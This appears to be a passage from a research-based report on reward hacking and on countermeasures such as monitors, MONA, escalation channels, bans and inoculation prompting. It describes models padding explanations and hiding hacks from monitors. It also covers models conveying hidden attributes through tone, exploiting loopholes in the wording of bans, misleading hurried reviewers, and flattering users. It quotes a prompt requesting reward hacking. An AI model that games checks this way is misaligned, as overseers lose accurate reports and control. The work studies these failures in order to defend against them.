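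They then made seven versions of this check, each with a flaw that real evaluators have. Before training, they measured how often each version gave the higher score to the worse of two explanations, counting ties as half. The version that scored only the stated decision did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. A *sufficiency* check, which scores whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision, ranked 20.8% of pairs wrongly.

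Next they trained a model with 4 billion parameters against each check for 150 steps, while the exact program scored every explanation in the background. True quality on unseen rule lists started at 0.731.

| Check used in training | Its fault | True quality after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Language model identifies the cited features | Some misreadings | 0.865 |
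| Outdated rules | One rule missing | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Similar features look the same | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Random misreading of 5% of features | Noise | 0.821 |
| Random misreading of 15% of features | Noise | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Random misreading of 30% of features | Noise | 0.641 |
| Decision only | Ignores the reasons | 0.714 |
| Recall only | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.692 |
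| Sufficiency | Ignores irrelevant features | 0.667 and 0.639 |

In the first sufficiency run, the final score from the flawed check was 0.940, while true quality had dropped from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. Adding an irrelevant feature never makes a sufficient set insufficient, so citing almost every feature is a safe way to get a full score. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in this run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One late explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered, and scored 1.00 on the sufficiency check and 0.55 on the exact one. The explanations did not get longer, so a limit on length would have missed the padding.

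The decision-only check also wasted most of the training. The training method rewards an explanation for scoring above other explanations of the same case. In 137 of the 150 training steps, all the explanations stated the right decision and got full marks, so the model learned nothing from them.

A check can be wrong about absolute quality and still be useful if it ranks explanations correctly. The outdated rules gave scores that were far too low, but training on them worked about as well as training on the exact reward. For the same amount of misranking, checks that overrated explanations did about 2.3 times as much damage as checks that underrated them. Overrating rewards some bad behaviour that the model can learn, while underrating mostly wastes good examples.

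Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and a second model family. The sufficiency check lowered true quality in all ten runs, seven times by a clear margin, but the drop ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment. They tested several explanations for the difference, and none held up. All the trained models had about 4 billion parameters, and the only task was explaining decisions made by rules.

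The reward is also "exact" only in the sense that a program can calculate it without error. The padding model had the highest average exact score of the six models tested (0.779) on five real access policies they had not seen, although the differences between models were within the margin of error. Someone who wants to know why the system blocked an email might still find a list of nearly every feature useless.

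### Forbidden steps in coding

An evaluator with a list of forbidden steps does not have to decide whether each step is correct. The best-documented example is the monitor in *The Verification Horizon*, which penalised known shortcuts during training. It cut the share of attempts that passed using one of these shortcuts from 28.57% to 0.56%.

The Qwen Team had first tried to remove the shortcuts from the environment, which seems to have made several of them less rewarding. Attempts that searched a project's stored history passed 57% of the time, and attempts that interfered with the test machinery passed 41% of the time, compared with 60% overall. Attempts that looked up the fix in outside sources still passed slightly more often than average, at 62%. These figures don't prove that the less successful shortcuts were useless, because agents may try them mostly on tasks they can't solve. Agents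 still searched the history in 21% of attempts.

After each period of training, a reviewing model inspects a sample of attempts, mainly those that passed or triggered the monitor. New shortcuts that recur are then added to the monitor's list. A shortcut nobody has anticipated earns full reward until a reviewer notices it.

Agents tried a listed shortcut in 37.76% of attempts without the monitor and 1.31% with it. Late in the unmonitored run, the test score stayed high while the share of clean passes fell sharply.

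The Qwen Team also filtered out bad tasks before training. A model explored each task's environment and judged whether the instructions were clear and the tests matched them. In one rejected task, the whole instruction was "do-while loop", but the tests also required two unrelated operators. In another, the tests expected a misspelled message. An honest agent can hardly pass such tests, so they mainly reward agents that find out what the tests check for. The paper's introduction credits the filter and the monitor together for the fall in shortcut passes, but the experiment compared training with and without the monitor, so the filter's share is unknown.

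A monitor of this kind lets an agent reason badly as long as it breaks no rule. It can also penalise honest work. Programmers often read a project's history to learn why someone wrote a line the way they did, and in a command log this can look like a search for the fix.

### Approval without rewarding the outcome

Marking steps and banning them both depend on an evaluator who can recognise a bad step. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method for agents whose plans people can't follow well enough to judge. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the step with the highest value of

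reward for this step + expected rewards for all later steps

MONA replaces the second term:

reward for this step + overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later

The agent can still make long plans, but only ones whose steps look worthwhile to the overseer at the time. If an early step secretly prepares a later cheat, the reward from the cheat does not reinforce that step. Uesato and colleagues had similarly argued that if users rate each of an assistant's actions separately, training gives the assistant no incentive to change users' preferences to make them easier to please.

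Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then code to pass them. It earned a reward for each test that was valid and correct, whether or not the tests covered the task. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower in training but better on a separate set of good tests. Both versions received the same rewards for each step and differed only in that MONA did not pass the reward for the code back to the step that wrote the tests.

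In the second setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers constructed the data so that cash flow pointed to the right decision 70% of the time and nationality 100% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered the monitor, because it conveyed nationality through tone. For a Welsh applicant whom it should accept, it wrote approvingly of a low ratio of debt to income, while for an English applicant with identical finances, it wrote with concern about how little money was left over. With MONA, changing the nationality made almost no difference to the decisions.

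The third was a simple grid game. An agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box in the hole. If the honest solution takes 10 moves, it earns 0.90. An agent that first blocks the camera with one box can then push both into the hole, and if that takes 30 moves, it earns 1.70. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but the MONA agent did not. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all, though a medium planning range still produced good play without cheating.

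The method fails if the approval of a step depends on what happens after it. In the loan task, the researchers tried approving each summary based on the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it. The tone of the summaries soon conveyed nationality again, because this led the copy to better decisions. Scoring a step by the success of its continuations has the same flaw, and Farquhar and colleagues rule it out.

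MONA doesn't help with gaming that takes only one step. In the programming task, the model could still hard-code the expected outputs. It could also learn to describe a poor step persuasively. Developers therefore need to keep each step small enough to evaluate accurately, which gets harder as a single action can do more.

MONA also reduces performance, since the agent can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, which they considered too weak and too rarely used for important work to justify that loss. The Hugging Face break-in, in which hundreds of agents combined many small steps, has since strengthened the case for MONA.

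### Whether the written steps are the real ones

An independent log can record the commands a coding agent runs, but an evaluator checking a model's reasoning sees only what the model wrote. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that most of the reasoning happens inside the network and may not match the text.

Researchers call written reasoning *faithful* if it reflects how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) defines reasoning as faithful when information from the question reaches the answer through the written steps rather than bypassing them. One test is to alter the steps and see whether the answer changes. If it doesn't, the model probably didn't use the steps to reach its answer.

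Several experiments have planted an answer in the question to see whether models admit using it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the planted answer about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. In one trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4, an analysis of the model's internal activity showed that it had worked backwards, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4. Its written reasoning looked like an ordinary calculation.

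A step-checker may reward a neat derivation that the model produced after it had already reached the answer. It may also penalise sound work, because models sometimes write down a mistake and then correct it internally without writing the correction.

A model's written steps seem most trustworthy when it needs them to solve the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful if the model needed it to do the task, and another in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. Process supervision of written reasoning should therefore work best on problems that are hard for the model. However, training against a monitor can teach a model to conceal what it is doing, even on these problems.

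*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) finds signs of unfaithful reasoning in how meaning develops across many layers of the network, rather than in any single layer. Such methods need access to the model's internals, which an outside evaluator rarely has.

Often a simpler experiment is enough. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether nationality mattered by changing only the nationality and comparing the decisions, so they did not have to interpret the loan summaries. An evaluator who suspects that an agent relied on a leaked answer can likewise replace it with a wrong one and check whether the wrong answer appears in the agent's work.

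### A valid method that the checker rejects

An agent might repair the date program with a compact formula that is correct but that no maintainer has seen before, and that takes an expert an afternoon to confirm. The labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025) would count this step as bad, because they require that a reader be able to verify a good step from common knowledge, a simple calculation or a quick reference. The same instructions accept a logical step that leads nowhere, so training on these labels favours a familiar approach that fails over an unfamiliar one that works.

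Even a fairly accurate checker rejects many long, valid solutions. If it wrongly rejects 2% of valid steps, independently of one another, it will reject at least one step in about 33% of valid 20-step solutions. The rate of wrong rejections per step is probably higher for unusual methods.

The best-known example of such a step comes from the board game Go. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that top players took for a blunder but later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that an agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely to learn this move, because no overseer would have approved it.

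Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an overseer could better judge whether a step will help by commissioning a research team or opening a prediction market. In the loan task, however, traders might notice the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, and their forecast would then count in favor of the cheating. The agent could also explain why its step is a good idea, but that gives it more opportunity to persuade the overseer.

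Evaluators can also keep "wrong" separate from "could not verify", giving an unverified step neither credit nor a penalty until an expert has looked at it. This protects the unusual formula but adds some delay. An agent could also avoid penalties by making its bad steps hard to follow, so the experts would have to review enough unverified steps to make that risky.

Uesato and colleagues recommend judging by outcomes wherever a reliable and complete measure of them exists, and judging the process elsewhere. Go has such a measure, because the rules determine who won. The date formula nearly does too. The modern calendar repeats every 400 years (146,097 days), so a computer can check the formula against a trusted calendar for every day of the cycle. If the two always agree, a reviewer's doubts about the method are no reason to reject the formula.

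## How countermeasures create new ways to game

Without the flawed check on its reasoning, the model that padded its explanations would have gained nothing from padding. The general argument that countermeasures backfire in this way has three premises:

1. A countermeasure either produces a score of its own or decides which work gets through.
2. It makes errors.
3. An agent under pressure finds the errors that pay.

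The first premise holds for monitors, judges, extra tests and permission checks, but not for countermeasures that only take something away, such as deleting an answer file or weakening a reward. A tamper-evident log becomes a measure only once someone penalises agents for what it contains.

The second is nearly always true, except for tasks small enough to check completely, like the calendar formula. But the pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. If a monitor misses one kind of cheating every time, that kind is a dependable way past it, which would not be true if the monitor missed the same share of cheating at random.

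The third premise is the weakest. The agent, or the process that trains it, has to learn from what the countermeasure accepts and rejects, and exploiting the error has to bring more reward than honest work. More contact with the countermeasure can speed up this learning. *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* describes a field experiment with vendors who illegally sold an endangered fish. Random inspections reduced sales much more than inspections on a predictable schedule did. More frequent inspections backfired because the vendors learned faster how to cheat.

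The argument also treats two different outcomes as one. *New gaming* benefits the gamer only because the countermeasure exists, as padding did. *Displaced gaming* was already possible and becomes attractive when the countermeasure blocks an easier method. An evaluator can distinguish them by asking whether the behaviour would still benefit the gamer without the countermeasure. When new gaming fools a detector, the evaluator also can no longer tell how much gaming there is.

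### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

Suppose a developer penalises a coding agent whenever a monitor flags its work. Training now favours whatever maximises

task reward − penalty × (chance that the monitor flags the attempt)

The agent can do better on the second term by cheating less, or by cheating in ways the monitor misses.

Baker and colleagues reported an early example in 2025, using a language model to watch another model's written reasoning for signs of reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) summarises their result as showing that penalising what such a monitor finds can lead the model to keep hacking and obscure its reasoning.

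Wong and colleagues then studied what makes this more or less likely. They built three training environments in which a small model, Qwen3-4B, learns to hack without encouragement, and ran every experiment with ten random seeds.

| Environment | Honest task | Loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Solve medium and hard programming problems | An answer can replace the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | Answer a patient's question as a physician would | A wrong answer earns half marks if it agrees with the patient's suggested diagnosis |
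| Biographies | Write an accurate, detailed paragraph about a famous person | Detail counts double, so invented facts pay |

In the biographies, unmonitored training raised the detail score from 0.30 to 0.96, while the share of claims the fact-checker could support fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

For the coding environment, Wong and colleagues first tried two simple monitors. One was a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, trained on examples of deception from other settings. The other was a judge, the much larger model Qwen3 235B, which read the finished answer. A flag subtracted as much reward as a correct solution added. In most runs, the model still learned to hack. After training with the judge, it solved only slightly more problems than before training, and with the probe it solved slightly fewer.

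Hacks that got past the judge were more likely to include explanations and printed messages that made them look like ordinary testing. Explanatory sections followed the code in 5% of hacks in unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with the judge, even though the judge was instructed not to trust comments or justifications. Each feature had only a tiny correlation with the judge's errors, so no single one explained much of its failure.

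The probe failed in two stages. At first, the model used hacks that the probe had always been bad at recognising. Later, the model's internal activity changed, so the probe gave lower scores than it would have given for the same text in the original model.

Evasion also worked against judges not used in training. In three runs, accuracy fell by 43% for the judge used in training and by 30–34% for three other judges. A judge that a developer holds out as a test may therefore lose much of its accuracy too.

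In one run, a very sensitive probe suppressed hacking completely, but the model still learned to evade it. The probe initially flagged about 60% of answers, all wrongly, and training reduced these false alarms by changing the model's internal activity. Afterwards the probe detected only 48% of a set of known hacks, down from 89%, a decline that could not be seen from the model's answers alone.

### Why random errors did less harm

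To separate accuracy from exploitability, Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that gave the correct verdict except in a fixed share of cases, chosen at random, where they gave the opposite one. The model can't learn to exploit these errors because they follow no pattern. Simulated monitors with 90% and 70% accuracy suppressed hacking as well as or better than the real ones. In a benchmark before training, the judge had been 86% accurate and the probe 76%, so the 70% monitor matched or beat monitors with higher benchmark accuracy.

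The rewards explain part of this. In the coding environment, code that runs earns 0.5, passing the tests earns another 3, and a flag costs 3. Let *d* be the share of hacks that the monitor catches, *f* the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags, and *s* the share of problems that the model can solve honestly. If every answer runs and every hack passes, then

average reward for hacking = 3.5 − 3*d*

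average reward for honest work = 0.5 + 3*s* − 3*f*

When hacking began to spread, the model was solving about 35% of problems. With the 90% monitor (*d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.1), hacking earned 0.8 on average and honest work about 1.25. In general, honest work pays better when

*d* − *f* > 1 − *s*

This is the threshold for random audits with no added penalty, plus an allowance for false alarms. With *s* = 0.35, the left side has to exceed 0.65. In the benchmark, the judge caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest answers, which gives 0.64. The figure for the probe was only 0.41. By this calculation, hacking was already rewarded slightly more than honest work under the judge, and much more under the probe, before the model had learned to evade detection.

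The 90% monitor therefore had an advantage besides its random errors, because it caught far more hacks. The 70% monitor is a fairer comparison. It did at least as well as both real monitors, even though its figure of 0.40 is lower than theirs.

### How hard to push

The model learned to hack despite weak or infrequent penalties. When the penalty was stronger, growing with the monitor's score up to twice the value of a correct solution, 40% of runs collapsed into wrong answers, often trivial ones that made no attempt at the problem. The monitor rarely flagged these, so they earned more than honest failed attempts that it did flag.

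A developer can also *screen* the flagged attempts, leaving them out of training instead of penalising them. Screening with the probe prevented the change in internal activity, but the model still found hacks that the probe missed.

Screening failed in four of ten runs even with perfect labels. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it replaced the tests, passed its own tests and failed the real ones. Answers that replaced the tests but also solved the problem stayed in the training data, so training kept reinforcing test replacement.

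Wong and colleagues used these lessons to redesign the monitors for the other two environments. They made the monitors more sensitive, used stronger judges, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and screened with probes instead of penalising. In medical chat, the improved judge cut the rate of hacking by 23 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without the loophole. In the biographies, the improved judge cut hacking by 86 points, where the simple judge had not reduced it, while the improved probe cut it by only 9 points.

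Greater sensitivity also brings more false alarms. On a benchmark, the improved medical probe caught 75% of hacks but flagged 48% of clean answers. Wong and colleagues say that none of their methods fully removed hacking without hurting performance. They also knew every loophole in advance and tested only one small model, which wrote no reasoning before its answers. A larger model might learn to evade detection more subtly, but developers would probably use stronger judges too.

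### Gaming that moves elsewhere

A countermeasure can work as intended against one method of gaming but push people toward another. Yang (2008), in *Can Enforcement Backfire?*, measured this in Philippine customs, where importers often understated the value of goods to pay less duty.

The government paid private firms to inspect goods from nine Asian countries before shipment. Shipments declared at under $5,000 were exempt, so importers split large shipments or understated their value to get below the limit. The government lowered the limit to $2,500 in May 1990 and to $500 that November. The share of imports declared at $500 to $2,500 jumped after the first change and dropped just as sharply after the second.

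Yang compared these imports with goods from countries where no inspection was required. The reform reduced the share of imports declared at $500 to $5,000 by 1.7 percentage points, but the share going to export processing zones rose by 2.7 points. Licensed manufacturers in these zones could import materials without duty or inspection, and local informants told Yang that some of the goods ended up on the domestic market. Yang found no detectable change in total duty avoidance across all the observable routes.

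Yang estimates that the reform also lost a net $36.8 million over 15 months. It brought in or saved about $24.6 million, but extra inspections cost $28.0 million and the shift to the zones cost another $33.3 million in duties.

Yang explains the shift with a model in which each way of smuggling has a fixed cost and a cost that rises with the square of the share smuggled:

profit = duty owed × share smuggled − *c* × (share smuggled)² − fixed cost

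Suppose an importer owes 100 in duty. Splitting shipments has *c* = 100 and no fixed cost, so the importer does best by smuggling 50%, for a profit of 25. Using a zone has *c* = 62.5 but a fixed cost of 20, so the importer does best by smuggling 80%, for a profit of 20. The importer therefore splits shipments. If enforcement doubles *c* for splitting, the profit from splitting falls to 12.5, so the importer switches to the zone and smuggles 80% instead of 50%.

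An importer who owes only 50 could never recover the zone's fixed cost, so he keeps splitting shipments and smuggles less. The model therefore predicts more displacement where more duty is at stake, and Yang found more displacement for goods with high tariffs and high import volumes.

Some firms may have moved into the zones legally, and importers may also have used routes that the data don't show. Displacement on this scale isn't inevitable, and Yang notes that earlier studies of crime usually found little or none. Displacement is most likely when enforcement targets one of several routes and another is expensive to set up but cheap to use.

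Finding a software exploit may take a long search, but repeating it takes almost no effort. BenchJack often found another way to exploit a benchmark after a coding agent had patched the first. A countermeasure therefore needs to be judged by its effect on the total amount of gaming. If the customs office had tracked only low-value shipments, the Philippine reform would have looked like a success.

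### Weaknesses in the added parts

Each judge, test or official that an evaluator adds can also fail. An agent can write to persuade a judge, and giving the judge more time to think doesn't reliably fix this. When Wong and colleagues let two judges reason before giving a verdict, one was more accurate by the end of training and the other was less accurate. The second judge seemed to become more receptive to comments that justified overwriting the tests.

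Tests written to close a loophole can be wrong too. Most of the ones Rajan checked rejected the reference solution, so they rewarded only gaming. In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Francesca Gomez cites a benchmark of deliberately impossible tasks on which leading models cheated up to 76% of the time. The OpenAI evaluation that led to the Hugging Face break-in included 198 tasks that no model had solved before. Those tasks made up 22% of the total but 93% of what the agents discussed on their message board.

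Secrecy about scoring can mislead agents as well as restrain them. According to Gomez, the OpenAI agents kept attacking because they mistakenly believed the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had used the intended security flaw.

Secret rules and discretion also give evaluators power they may abuse. Customs officials in some countries could once value goods by minimum or reference prices instead of the importer's invoice. This can expose a false invoice, but it also lets an importer negotiate a low value with a corrupt official. *Accession to the World Trade Organization and Tariff Evasion* (Javorcik and Narciso, 2013) studied countries that had to give up this discretion when they joined the organisation. Accepting the exporter's invoice removed this opportunity for evasion, but some of the evasion took other forms.

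### Easier tasks and a way to report broken ones

Developers can also reduce the pressure to cheat instead of adding another detector. Wong and colleagues tested this by giving the model easier coding problems. On the standard set, where the model began with a success rate of about 20%, every unmonitored run learned to hack. On the easier set, where it began at 49%, only 60% of runs did. Training for twice as long made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed the hacking. This fits the formula, because a higher *s* increases the reward for honest work. But the improvement is modest, and developers need some hard problems to teach a model anything new.

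Gomez tried giving agents another option when a task was broken, an *escalation channel*, which is a tool for reporting a problem to an independent authority. The experiment used nine programming problems with faulty checkers. Some checkers rejected valid answers, and others relied on wrong test data. Eight leading models tried each problem five times under each condition.

| Condition | Attempts with reward hacking |
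|---|---|
| No addition | 23.6% |
| One sentence against hacking | 16.9% |
| Escalation channel | 15.0% |
| Written policy against hacking | 9.7% |
| Policy and channel | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the channel, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely, and the share of problems solved did not detectably fall. Of the 154 reports the agents filed, 153 correctly identified the fault. Without the tool, the agents had often noticed the fault while reasoning but rarely mentioned it in their answers.

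Both exceptions were Google models. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked more often with only the channel (28.9%) or only the policy (31.1%) than with neither. Gomez counted any change to a test file as hacking, which included some fairly harmless changes. In 30 of the 35 cases without an intervention, the agent changed the file but also submitted a correct solution. Part of the improvement is therefore that agents stopped repairing a broken checker themselves.

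The tool's instructions told agents that reporting was always better than gaming the tests, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from the effect of that advice. The experiment also used only nine problems, all from one source. An escalation channel helps mainly when there is a fault to report, and much less when an agent is stuck on a sound but difficult task.

Agents can also game countermeasures that rely on their reports. Gomez cites work by Ye and Steinhardt in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate competitors. OpenAI has proposed training graders that reward agents for identifying broken tasks and stopping safely. If those graders make mistakes, an agent could earn reward by declaring a hard task broken, so someone would have to verify the reports.

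### Warnings and bans

The easiest countermeasure is to tell the agent not to cheat. An earlier experiment with games, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), found that models sometimes hacked even when the instructions explicitly forbade it. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, then tested how much the wording matters. For 89 command-line tasks, they put the reference solution and the tests in a folder called "admin", with a note on what the files were for, and used software to record every access to the files.

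Each model ran under five conditions: no warning, a vague warning about hacking, a warning about a possible information leak, a ban on opening solution or test files, and a ban on reading that particular folder.

| Model | No warning | Vague warning | Leak warning | Files banned | Folder banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
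| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the five models, the vague warning cut hacking by 43–54%, and a precise ban nearly ended it. But a designer who knows exactly where the leak is can remove it, so Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic condition. Under that warning, even the best model hacked in about one run in eight.

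Gemini's rate rose after the vague warning. Each condition had fewer than 90 runs, so a 12-point difference could be chance, but chance doesn't explain Gemini's high rate in all of the first three conditions. In one run, it evaluated whether the solution file was a forbidden shortcut and classified using it as legitimate problem-solving.

An agent can also follow the wording of a ban while defeating its purpose. In one run, after GLM-5.2 had executed the solution script, it noted that the instruction prohibited reading the folder's contents but did not mention running them. This is a minor new form of gaming, since only the ban's wording made the difference between reading and running matter. Rules that describe the purpose ("solve the task on your own") leave less room for this than rules that name a folder.

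The rates count any access to the planted files, even when the agent was open about it. For example, Claude Opus 5 once told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The rates also exclude every other kind of hack, so a rate of 0% doesn't mean that a model solved all its tasks honestly.

### Permission to cheat during training

In *inoculation prompting*, developers include an instruction during training that permits or requests the unwanted behaviour instead of banning it, and they leave the instruction out when they release the model. The model comes to associate the behaviour with the instruction and shows the behaviour less often when the instruction is absent. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) prints one such prompt, "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity", with the explanation that this will help the developers understand their training environments.

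The method is partly meant to prevent *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations. A model that has learned to cheat only when asked should be less prone to this. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic used the method in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup for Claude Mythos Preview.

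Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that inoculated models looked well behaved on standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instruction. Even a prompt with the opposite meaning could trigger the bad behaviour if its form was similar. The effect was smaller when the models trained on their own outputs or on examples with written reasoning, but it didn't disappear.

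Diluting bad examples with good ones had the same flaw. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% harmless chat. The model gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of ordinary questions, but to 25% when the researchers asked it to answer in a code template. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have concluded that the training had done no harm.

Other work confirms that cues besides the original instruction can trigger the behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes using a special marker at an earlier stage of training, and every related cue the researchers tried increased misaligned behaviour. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026), prompts brought back more of the behaviour when they produced internal activity closer to that of the original instruction.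 Developers could use this similarity to look for triggers before release.

Africa and Holmes tried to close the gap with an instruction that users can't type. They added a new token (a unit of text, like a word) to the model's vocabulary and taught the model that it stood for the unwanted behaviour. They then used the token as the inoculation prompt and removed it before release. The table shows results for three open models they trained on examples of reward hacking. The gaming score, from 0 to 100, measures how far the model gamed a stated metric without being instructed to. The last two columns show how often the model gave misaligned answers when a user typed the English instruction.

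| Model | Gaming score, no inoculation | Gaming score, English prompt | Gaming score, new token | Misaligned, English prompt | Misaligned, new token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 78.4 | 16.9 | 15.4 | 14.7% | 1.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 80.7 | 17.7 | 15.3 | 7.5% | 3.4% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 44.2 | 31.3 | 18.6 | 4.0% | 0.0% |

The new token greatly reduced gaming in all three models and ordinary inoculation did so in two, but neither eliminated it. The token's advantage against typed instructions was larger in a separate test of hard-coded programming answers. When given the typed English instruction, Qwen hard-coded 75.6% of its answers after ordinary inoculation and 29.7% after the token version, which was about the untrained model's rate. With Gemma, the token barely helped: the rate was 80.1% after ordinary inoculation and 73.7% after the token version.

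The token version failed for flattery and harassment. An attacker with access to the weights could use automated search to find prompts that restored much of the behaviour in two of the three models trained on harmful advice. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides the behaviour without deleting it.

They also cite evidence that inoculation prompting only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Their own models learned from fixed examples instead. The limited protection is unsurprising, because a hack that passes the tests earns the full reward with or without the inoculation prompt. A developer who uses inoculation therefore still has to fix the tests.

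## Kinds of gaming without a reliable defence

A developer can repair a faulty test only after somebody has noticed the fault. With some kinds of gaming nobody is able to notice, or the agent behaves well whenever anyone could. Call a defence *reliable* if it meets three conditions:

- Someone can tell gamed work from honest work.
- The agent can't foresee when they will look.
- The agent can't influence what they conclude.

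The computer check of the date formula meets all the conditions. It finds any wrong date, and persuasive comments in the code don't affect it. It also covers every day of the calendar cycle, which leaves no unchecked cases to exploit. Evaluator persuasion, test recognition and unsettled goals each break at least one condition, and checking more often doesn't help.

### Work that the judge can't verify

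Suppose a coding agent submits a payment system design with a confident explanation, and the reviewer has ten minutes to review it. If the reviewer can't tell a sound design from one that only looks sound, the agent gets the same approval for either.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answer was right, then compared the verdicts with the known answers. The tasks were programming problems and questions about long stories. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the models were no better at the tasks but were better at convincing people that their answers were right. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs. Without being asked to mislead anyone, the models had learned to pick or invent supporting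 evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed the tests a hurried reviewer would think of.

Training on reviewer approval rewards a model for getting wrong answers approved. Suppose a hypothetical model is right half the time, and reviewers approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Its overall approval rate is 60%. If training raises approval of wrong answers to 64%, the overall rate rises to 72%, although the model is still right half the time.

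The problem persists in newer models. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to address reviewers whom their instructions had never mentioned. The agents had also gamed a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. MIRI describes a case at OpenAI in which a reward model gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained on those scores mentioned such creatures more often, and the developers then used these models' answers to train other models. Frequent mentions of goblins are easy to notice, but a reward model that slightly favours answers with a confident tone could cause the same feedback loop, and few people would notice.

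There is a partial test for persuasion that doesn't require knowing the right answer. CheatBench, which the Center for AI Safety developed, measures cheating in ten kinds of task, and one of them is *sycophancy*, or telling users what they want to hear. Phan and colleagues ask a model for the probability of an uncertain event, with and without a sentence about what the user believes or has invested in. The score is

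shift towards the user's view / room left in that direction

If a model gives a probability of 40% without the sentence and 46% to a user who expects the event, it has moved 6 of the 60 available points and scores 10%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 35%. Telling the models not to "cheat or be sneaky" made little difference. GPT-6 Astra's score went from 9% to 8% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 9% to 11%, though the same kind of reminder greatly reduced their other cheating. Comparing answers with and without a cue works only if the tester has thought of the cue and can remove it.

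### Debate, critics and confessions

One proposed remedy is *debate*, in which two models argue for different answers and a less informed judge decides. Khan and colleagues (2024) tried it with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote the text, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time with debate. For language model judges, the figures were 48% and 76%.

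The marked quotations probably account for much of this, because the judges could trust them. In a later comparison, also from 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate beat simply asking the judge when the debaters had read something the judge hadn't. Results were mixed on other tasks, which are closer to the situation of a reviewer who can read the whole payment design but doesn't understand it. Debate helps when one side can reduce the dispute to a point the judge can check.

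Another approach is to give the judge an assistant that looks for faults. In a 2024 experiment at OpenAI, reviewers preferred a critic model's comments on faulty code to those of human critics in 63% of cases where the errors had arisen naturally. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist. Good writing can sway which critique reviewers prefer, so the number of real bugs found matters more than the 63%. When an assistant gives a specific input on which the code fails, the reviewer can check the claim by running the code on that input.

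The easiest check is to ask the agent whether it cheated. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, tried this after its tests of hacking ability. Models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Even when they admitted the action, they often said it was allowed. AISI thinks some of this may be real misunderstanding, which matters when nobody has spelled out the goal.

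### Cars that recognised a test

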